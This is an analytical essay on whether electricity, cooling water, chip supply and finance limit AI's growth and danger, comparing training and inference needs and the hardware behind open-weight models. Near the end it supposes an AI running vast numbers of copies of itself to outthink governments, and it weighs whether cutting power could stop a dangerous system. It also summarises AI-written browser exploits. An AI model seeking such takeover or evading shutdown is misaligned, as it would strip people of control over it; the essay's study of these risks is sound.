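Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, but the time horizons that METR measures were still lengthening fast in November 2026. His deadline for scaling has not fully passed, so the year's evidence doesn't refute his forecast about chips. It does weaken the inference that AI will improve slowly if chips do, because developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed halves every six to eight months. Dettmers himself allows that a small company could build the best model by innovating instead of scaling up, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that hardware settles the matter.

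### A mind that runs on 12 watts

Every version of the energy argument has to account for the human brain, which uses between 12 and 20 watts. No law of physics requires human-level intelligence to use more than that, even if computers do. Stiefel and Coggan accept this. They think superintelligence is possible in principle, and suggest that a machine built from large organic molecules might be as efficient as a brain.

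Sandberg was answering an earlier version of the argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that computers would take about 120 years to become as efficient as the brain. Krauss assumed that efficiency doubled every three years, while Sandberg cited a doubling time of about a year and a half. But Sandberg objected mainly to the method, writing that choosing a number of operations for the brain and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". The same objection applies to the calculation based on Carlsmith's figure, so that calculation shows that the energy barrier could be low but doesn't prove that it is.

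Dettmers argues for a limit by pointing to human brains, which he writes could not have become much larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support both her own brain and her baby's. But that limit comes from digestion, and a 100-megawatt data centre already uses as much power as five million brains.

A brain's efficiency doesn't guarantee that silicon can match it. Sharma estimates that brains do roughly 30 to 3,000 times more per joule than current AI hardware. Olin-Ammentorp, who counts only the signals passing through synapses, finds that the best chips have already reached the lower end of the brain's range. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) cites a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims for a hundredfold improvement in chips within ten years.

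*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient conventional chips can become. It counts the energy lost in moving data along a chip's wires, which Dettmers emphasises, and concludes that efficiency could still rise about two-hundredfold. If the 700-watt chip improved that much, a million minds on Carlsmith's estimate would need about 10 megawatts. Even eight billion would need 84 gigawatts, or 7% of American generating capacity in 2022.

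## Electricity, cooling water and chips as limits on building AI

A company may be unable to build a superintelligence because it cannot get an electrical transformer, even if physics allows the system to run on a modest power supply. Ordinary shortages like this are the best evidence for the containment argument, and they are much easier to measure than the speed of a brain. But most shortages only slow growth until someone makes more of the scarce item. To show that harm would stop short of catastrophe, proponents would have to identify a shortage that money and time cannot fix.

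### How much electricity AI uses

The best-known worldwide figures for data centres' electricity use come from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. For the United States, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory multiplied the number of servers in use by the power each one draws, then added cooling and other overheads, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), starts instead from the data centres that companies are running, building and planning. All three count every data centre, including those that stream films or keep bank records. A forecast by the research firm Gartner, which Tom's Hardware reported, covers only AI servers.

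The table gives the figures in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a trillion watt-hours, about what 94,000 American households use in a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Recent use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of all electricity |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centres, United States | 192 TWh in 2024, 4.7% of all electricity | 649 TWh in 2030, 11.8% (range 521 to 843 TWh) |
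| EPRI | All data centres, United States | 4% to 5% of all electricity | 9% to 17% in 2030 |
| Gartner | AI servers alone, worldwide | 95 TWh in 2025 | 258 TWh in 2027 |

The first two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If American data centres used 649 TWh in 2030 and the whole world's used 950 TWh, the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh, not much more than the roughly 250 TWh it used in 2025. The IEA's own forecast for the United States, from early 2025, was only about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues based their figure on expected chip shipments and did not model whether the grid could supply them, so it is closer to what the chips would use if they all had power.

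Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects use at these data centres to triple by 2030. AI still uses only a few percent of American electricity, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%), as Ostrovsky notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

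Figures in gigawatts can make AI's consumption look larger than it is. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts global AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. Running at full power for a year, that capacity would use 263 TWh, nearly three times Gartner's figure for 2025. But Epoch AI counts the maximum that all the chips could draw at once, and many of them arrived during the year or were idle for part of it.

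National totals also don't show how concentrated the demand is. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in operation, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Even a grid that can easily spare 1% of its power may not have a transmission line that can carry that much to a single site.

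### Waiting for a grid connection

The United States has more trouble connecting new customers to electricity than generating it. According to the magazine Works in Progress, before a new data centre or power plant can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power and whether the grid needs upgrading. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, and the wait has since grown to 55 months.

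Equipment is scarce too. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for a transformer at four to five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity American developers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio paused new data-centre connections because its grid could not take the load.

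These delays do restrain AI. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend 75% more in 2026, yet the IEA barely changed its central forecast of demand in 2030 from a year earlier. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging. The agency also thinks demand could exceed its forecast after 2030, because companies are now investing in factories that make the scarce equipment.

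Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection has no backup, so it needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, noted that every major AI cluster apart from Musk's still ran on grid power.

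Data centres could also use spare capacity in the existing grid. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their equipment is underused the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours at full power. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Duke University report that estimates the spare capacity at roughly 100 gigawatts. Ostrovsky sensibly warns that data centres would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy.

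Companies go to this trouble because electricity is cheap compared with chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running that gigawatt constantly would cost about $610 million a year, or $3 billion over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 6% to the cost of the project, far less than the owner would lose by leaving the chips idle while waiting for cheaper power.

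### Neighbours who refuse

Money is less useful for overcoming local opposition to data centres, and some opponents have good reasons. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

The effect on electricity bills is harder to establish. Wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Yet retail prices in the states with the most data centres, such as Virginia, often rose by less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. A new data centre can lower other customers' bills if it helps pay for equipment the utility already has, but can raise them if the utility has to build more.

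Some opponents have won temporary bans on new data centres. The developers' side has gone to court, and a Heatmap headline reproduced in the newsletter Faster, Please! mentions lawsuits calling the bans unconstitutional. But a county can block data centres only within its own borders, and EPRI already sees capacity appearing outside the established data-centre regions as developers look for land and power, especially for large training sites.

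If enough places refused to host data centres, local opposition could restrain AI more firmly than any shortage of turbines. But that restraint would be a political choice and would depend on people continuing to refuse. It would also not single out dangerous AI, since neighbours object to noise, fumes and higher bills, which a data centre produces whether its models are dangerous or harmless.

### The largest training run that power allows

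In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. It concluded that about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible, which is 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 needed. Epoch calculated the power such a run would draw from a model that Meta had recently trained:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip accounted for up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all.
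2. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger.
3. By 2030, chips should do four times as much per watt, using 8-bit numbers should double that again, and training should last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
4. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 megawatts is between 5 and 6 gigawatts. Epoch gives 6.

Training for longer reduces the power a company needs at any moment but not the total energy, so a third step based on energy would save only a factor of eight.

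Six gigawatts is half a percent of American generating capacity, but nearly as much as the country's largest power station can produce. Epoch therefore considered both single sites and groups of sites linked by fast data connections. It estimated separately how large a run each possible constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
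| Power across linked sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that power would probably become the limiting factor first, followed by chips, but its estimated ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. Epoch also thought a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead, so the power limit is not permanent. In 2025 Epoch sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, some of them thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

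Training runs are still far below the limit. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch in July 2026, put recent frontier runs at around 10^26 operations, and Epoch's limit for 2030 is 2,000 times larger. Even if runs grew fourfold every year, the rate Epoch had assumed, they would not reach that limit until about the start of 2032.

A sceptic could read this as a sign that physical limits have already taken hold, although the size of a final training run is partly a choice, since AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models. A ceiling on the size of training runs restrains AI's abilities only if they depend mainly on size, and AI improved quickly in 2026 without enormous runs, as METR's lengthening time horizons show.

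### What cooling water does

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a modern data centre, liquid coolant flows through metal plates that absorb this heat, then transfers it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The coolant circulates in a closed loop, so little of it is used up. Most of the water a data centre consumes is lost when the heat is released outdoors.

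Data centres get rid of heat in two main ways. In evaporative cooling, water carries heat away as it evaporates. Each litre removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre that shed all its heat this way would lose about 3.6 million litres a day. In dry cooling, fans blow outside air across sealed coils, as in a car's radiator, without evaporating water. If the outside air is too warm, refrigeration equipment has to help. A company can truthfully advertise a closed loop around its chips and still evaporate a lot of water outside.

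American data centres consumed 21.2 billion litres of water on site in 2014 and 66 billion in 2023, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI’s Cooling Problem*. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, puts the consumption of the power stations that supplied them at about 800 billion litres in 2023, twelve times the on-site figure. Together, the power stations and data centres accounted for less than 1% of American water consumption, meaning water lost, mainly through evaporation, rather than returned to the local supply. On-site cooling alone accounted for less than 0.1%. If water use grew in step with the Berkeley forecast for electricity, the combined share in 2030 would still be under 4%.

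Data centres draw on local water supplies, though, and the local effects vary widely. The Pacific Institute (2026) reports withdrawals ranging from about 1,000 litres a day at one data centre to nearly 15 million at another. Local pipes and treatment works also have to cope with peak demand, which annual averages don't show. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) explains that evaporative cooling uses the most water in the hottest weather, when a large data centre can need more than 3.8 million litres a day and some planned ones could need 30 million.

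Data centres can use a large share of a small city's water. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google consumed about a billion litres in 2021, which it compared to the needs of three large cherry farms. By 2025 its consumption had doubled to nearly 2.1 billion litres, almost 40% of the city's total, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). Data centres in Hillsboro, another Oregon city, used 1.76% of the city's water that year, according to the City of Hillsboro (2026).

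Google kept expanding in The Dalles despite the scarcity of water, finishing one building in 2025 and planning to complete another in 2026. OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) reported that the city was meanwhile seeking federal forest land to enlarge its reservoir. The mayor said the request had nothing to do with Google, but the city's 2024 water plan had set aside at least 3.8 million litres a day for an unnamed industrial user, the same amount Google was using.

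A company that cannot get enough cooling water can usually buy more electricity instead. Google says it cools with water because this uses less energy than air cooling. It reports a cooling overhead of 6% at its second campus in The Dalles, compared with an industry average of 57%, but that average includes older, less efficient buildings, so the comparison overstates how much energy water cooling saves. EPRI also says that methods that save water can increase electricity use.

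Suppose the 100-megawatt data centre needs 10 megawatts for evaporative cooling or 25 for dry cooling. Dry cooling would save 3.6 million litres of water a day on site and use an extra 360,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At the 2023 average, generating that electricity would consume roughly 1.7 million litres of water, which cancels almost half the saving. But that water may come from a river hundreds of kilometres away, and wind turbines or solar panels would need hardly any. The average also includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, much of which would happen anyway.

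Dry cooling needs the most electricity on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are already straining the grid and a flexible data centre would have promised to use less. A water shortage can therefore make a power shortage worse, and a site short of both may be unusable. Developers can still build elsewhere, and ITIF expects new cooling systems to use little or no water. Water is a serious problem for some towns, but it is the weakest physical limit on AI as a whole.

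### Chips and memory

An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. Manufacturers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory, then join the stacks to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch identified memory and packaging as the main constraints on chip supply. The IEA reported in April 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

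The supply of AI chips has nevertheless kept growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing even faster in 2023. Customers notice the shortage mainly as rationing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying users of Anthropic's models ran into usage limits and outages in April because the company had too few servers.

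A frontier company can also get more chips while the world's total stays the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could have three to five times as much if they outbid everyone else. They could not afford this today, and other large companies would not readily give up their chips. But a shortage would probably hurt small users before it hurt frontier companies.

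Developers also get more out of the chips they have. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Companies have used these efficiency gains to do more work, so total electricity use has kept rising. If the supply of chips or power stopped growing, the same gains would let AI systems keep doing more with the existing supply.

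### Who pays, and what happens if they stop

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $280 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training often uses only about a fifth of that capacity, so the run would take roughly 140 million chip-hours. The experiments that precede it cost several times as much, and serving customers adds more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI expects that, if earlier trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts of power.

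Even the richest companies can't pay for this growth from their earnings indefinitely. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their businesses generate. Spending had been growing about 70% a year and cash 23%, so in June Epoch projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's cash left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. All five companies were still profitable, but FactSet (2026) describes them turning to loans, new shares and leases to cover the shortfall.

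Anthropic is an example of how a younger company borrows on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it is unprotected and last in line for repayment. Another $15.2 billion of debt is for data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

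Epoch concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That was reasonable, since some investors had lent to Anthropic without a guarantee. But most of the money depended on guarantees from suppliers that also profit from the AI boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as Broadcom was losing orders and becoming less able to honour its guarantee.

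Investors became more nervous in the autumn. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Investors were still funding AI, though, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might slow before 2030, along with tighter regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

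A funding collapse could halt AI's expansion faster than a shortage of electrical transformers. Developers would abandon half-built sites, chipmakers would lose orders, and AI companies would postpone their largest training runs. But the finished data centres would still exist. Under Anthropic's agreement, for example, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. Anyone who bought them cheaply would have a strong incentive to run them, because electricity costs little compared with new hardware. After the telecoms crash of 2001, bankrupt companies' fibre-optic cables similarly passed to new owners, who sold capacity at much lower prices.

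AI servers wear out, and Smith and colleagues assume they last five years on average, or four in their more pessimistic case. If nobody bought replacements, the world's AI capacity would shrink substantially by the early 2030s. That would happen only if AI were no longer worth the price of replacing worn-out chips, a far more severe collapse than a fall in share prices.

### A slower pace does not disarm existing models

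None of these shortages puts a fixed limit on AI, but they could slow it enough to matter a great deal. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases a hundredfold in about five years. If shortages cut the growth rate to 1.5-fold, the same increase takes more than eleven years. Six extra years would give researchers and governments far more time to address the risks of superintelligence than the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic did.

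The benefit of a limited electricity supply would shrink as technology improved. Epoch reports that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a company with a fixed supply of electricity could do more than five times as much computing after five years, provided it could afford to replace its chips. Better algorithms would add to this gain, although researchers might find them more slowly with fewer chips for experiments.

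Delay protects people only from models that do not exist yet. Existing models need no new power stations or chip factories, and a shortage affects them mainly by raising the price of renting hardware. That might deter someone who wanted to run thousands of copies for a month, but not someone who needed one copy for an afternoon. AEP Ohio's queue could postpone a model that a company hopes to train in 2028, but it does not affect the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since November 2026.

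## How much hardware and power a finished model needs

Training a frontier model takes a vast, expensive building full of hardware, but running one copy of the finished model takes much less hardware and power. Critics who expect physical limits to contain AI tend to picture a dangerous system filling the whole building.

The gap arises because training repeats its calculations for trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes a language model about two operations for every weight it uses. Training takes about three times as much work per token, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust each weight. Training often achieves about a fifth of a chip's capacity, and at that rate a single H100 chip would take about 16,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. To finish in four months, a company needs about 50,000 of these chips,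 drawing 85 megawatts.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the leading American open-weight model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only about 55 billion of them for each token, so each token takes about 110 billion operations. The computing used in a training run of 10^26 operations could produce about 900 trillion tokens, so someone who wants only a few million doesn't need 50,000 chips.

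### Chips, power and rent for one copy

Memory usually determines how many chips a copy needs, since all the weights must be in fast memory even if each token uses only a few of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The table estimates what one copy would need on H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. It assumes, as before, a rent of $2 an hour and 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the estimates are rounded up to whole servers.

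| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100 chips | Power | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 terabytes | 80 | 136 kilowatts | $160 |
| 8 | 3 terabytes | 40 | 68 kilowatts | $80 |
| 4 | 1.5 terabytes | 24 | 41 kilowatts | $48 |

Using fewer bits can make a model slightly less accurate, and long tasks need extra memory for the text so far. Newer chips hold more. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has over 2 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the 4-bit version, and draws about 14 kilowatts. Even the 136 kilowatts in the top row is less than a seven-hundredth of what a 100-megawatt data centre draws. The hardware in the bottom row draws about as much power as 34 American homes use on average, and would rent for about $1,150 a day.

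Most users don't rent chips. They pay a company to run the model for them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's own prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

The cost of training doesn't protect a model from copying either. A 1.5-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than three and a half hours.

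### How long the best abilities stay in large data centres

All this matters only if models that people can copy are good enough to be dangerous. To measure how far open models trail closed ones, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a combined index of tests and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Several earlier flagship models had been two to six months behind.

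Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for 2026 up to May, and its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to real work, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The public may therefore have more warning than these figures suggest, if the companies disclose what their private models can do.

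Home computers are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. One model in its data, EXAONE 4.0, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, has 32 billion weights and scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, and by August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 85%.

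Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practice may be longer. The data are also more than a year old, and since then the leading models have improved most visibly at tasks that take many hours. Small models may not have kept up. For now, a person with a gaming computer can run a capable model but not the best open one. The card in question, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, and it would take 47 of them to hold even the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

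### The energy and water behind one prompt

The most detailed published measurement of what a chatbot's answer uses comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. They recorded the power that the machines serving Gemini drew, added the data centres' overhead, and divided by the number of prompts:

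| Part of the system | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Machines that stand idle in case demand rises | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

Google's estimate would have been 0.10 watt-hours per prompt if it had counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI had put an average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 watt-hours but did not explain how he got the figure. Google also has an interest in a low number, but it published a method that others can criticise.

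Elsworth and colleagues calculated their median in an unusual way. They averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose this over a single average for all prompts because a few very long or inefficiently served prompts would have raised that average a lot. The median is a reasonable description of a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the total number of prompts would understate Gemini's energy use.

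The figure also excludes training, data storage, and the user's device and internet connection. The water figure includes only what evaporates in cooling the data centre. Power stations would consume roughly another 1.1 millilitres to generate 0.24 watt-hours, at the American average implied by the figures for 2023, or four times as much as the cooling.

Even so, the amounts are tiny. A million such prompts would take 260 litres of cooling water and 240 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an average American home uses in eight days. Elsworth and colleagues also found that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly through improvements to the models. Part of that fall may come from giving more of the work to smaller models.

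### Agents that work for hours

An agent uses far more energy than a chatbot, because it may run for a whole day, produce millions of tokens, and repeatedly reread its notes and results. Google's measurement doesn't cover this kind of work, so any estimate has to rely on assumptions.

Suppose 24 agents share the 24 chips in the bottom row of the first table, so each accounts for one chip and 1,700 watts. An eight-hour task would then use 13.6 kilowatt-hours, as much as 57,000 median prompts, and about 15 litres of cooling water at Google's rate. A million of these tasks would use as much electricity as nearly 1,300 American homes do in a year, compared with eight days of one home's supply for a million prompts.

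The true figure could be several times lower, because companies often serve many more users on the same chips. It would be 24 times higher for someone who ran a single agent on all 24 chips and left them mostly idle. At $2 an hour, the chip costs $16 for the eight hours, and the electricity costs about $1.

### The same ability from less training

Training costs still limit who can make a new model, but rising algorithmic efficiency lowers them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that the score depends on training like this:

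capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama, since Meta used the same recipe throughout each family. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

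This estimate is very uncertain. One Llama family alone gives a factor of four, another gives twenty, and the full range is from one, meaning no progress, to fifty. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from twelve models from a single company.

There is also evidence for a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it a further 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. However, their training runs were ten million times smaller than 10^26 operations, and they left out reinforcement learning. Size matters because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software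 intelligence explosion?*, many improvements help little in a small run and much more in a large one, so a group with few chips gets less out of the same discovery than a frontier company does.

At the faster rate, a sixfold improvement each year, matching a model whose training run cost $280 million would cost about $1.3 million three years later, which a small company could pay. At the slower rate, it would cost about $42 million.

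Anthropic's disclosure suggests that frontier training runs are already smaller than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. McCandlish also said that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. A run of that size would need about 5,000 H100s for four months, drawing 8.5 megawatts, and would be much harder to spot from outside than a multi-gigawatt site.

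That worries people who want governments to control AI by watching large data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) asks whether unmonitored computing power may already be enough to train something dangerous. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, in which case the most dangerous abilities may still need a large site. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Since most of it goes on experiments, a small group needs much less of it to repeat a discovery than to make one.

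### Which harms need scale

A sceptic can accept every figure above and reply that people aren't afraid of a single copy of last spring's best model. The most impressive results of 2026 came from large numbers of agents. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI used about 10,000 of them for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one chip per agent, that takes 17 megawatts, too much to hide in a garage. Spare chips are also hard to find, because demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of hardware, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anyone who wanted 10,000 chips for an attack would have to outbid paying businesses or already own a data centre.

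This is a good reply, and it is strongest against scenarios in which AI takes over the world. An AI would need to run an enormous number of copies of itself to replace human workers or outthink every government at once. A million agents using one chip each would draw more power than the largest AI data centre now in operation. Research on better AI also needs large amounts of computing power.

The reply is weaker on cost, because renting 10,000 chips for 88 hours would cost about $1.8 million, which a government or a large criminal gang could easily afford. Many kinds of serious harm also require far fewer than 10,000 agents. The table applies the same assumptions to several cases.

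| What somebody wants to do | What has to run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Write an attack on one piece of software | One copy, for hours or days | 41 kilowatts or less |
| Get advice on making a weapon | A share of one copy | A few kilowatts at most |
| Hold short conversations with ten million people in a month | 200 million prompts | 70 kilowatts, at Google's efficiency |
| Set 10,000 agents to work on one problem | 10,000 chips | 17 megawatts |
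| Replace a million skilled workers | A million chips | 1.7 gigawatts |

Epoch's researchers demonstrated the first case in October 2026. Mozilla publishes fixes to the Firefox browser's code before the fixed version reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. The researchers gave this job to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, and each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim. $1,000 would pay for about 21 hours on the 24 rented chips.

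An attack on one browser is far from a catastrophe, but malicious software can spread without further help from the AI that wrote it. In 2017 NotPetya, a program that Russian military hackers had released against Ukraine, copied itself from one company's network to the next and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world, ten times the Californian threshold. It ran on its victims' computers, so its makers needed no data centre. Whether an open model could write something as destructive depends on how capable the model is and how well companies defend their networks, and a shortage of electricity would have little effect on either.

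Biological weapons are similar. The beginners in the Boston laboratory trial had all the computing power they could use, but a lack of practical skill held most of them back. If better models ever overcome that difficulty, a few hundred answers from a shared copy of a model would be enough.

The conversations needed for mass persuasion take very little energy. A propagandist one-tenth as efficient as Google would need only 700 kilowatts to talk with ten million people. Reaching those people and getting them to listen would be much harder than powering the chips.

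## Whether AI could be stopped by cutting its power

Shortages of electricity and chips don't remove the danger from a model that already exists, but people could still switch it off on purpose. Probably the most familiar reply to warnings about AI is that it runs on computers, which need electricity, so somebody can always cut the power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes a version of this reply from President Trump, who said that people "always have something to stop them".

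The physics supports this reply. No program can calculate without power, however intelligent it is, so the people pulling the plug do not have to outwit it. The largest data centres are also easy to find, since they stay in one place, show up on satellite images and draw as much electricity as a city. But the reply is about what people would manage to do in an emergency, and it works only if five things are true:

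1. People notice the danger early enough to prevent most of the harm.
2. They know which machines are responsible.
3. Somebody has the legal authority and the practical means to stop those machines.
4. That person is willing to bear the cost.
5. Nobody else keeps the same system, or an equally dangerous one, running.

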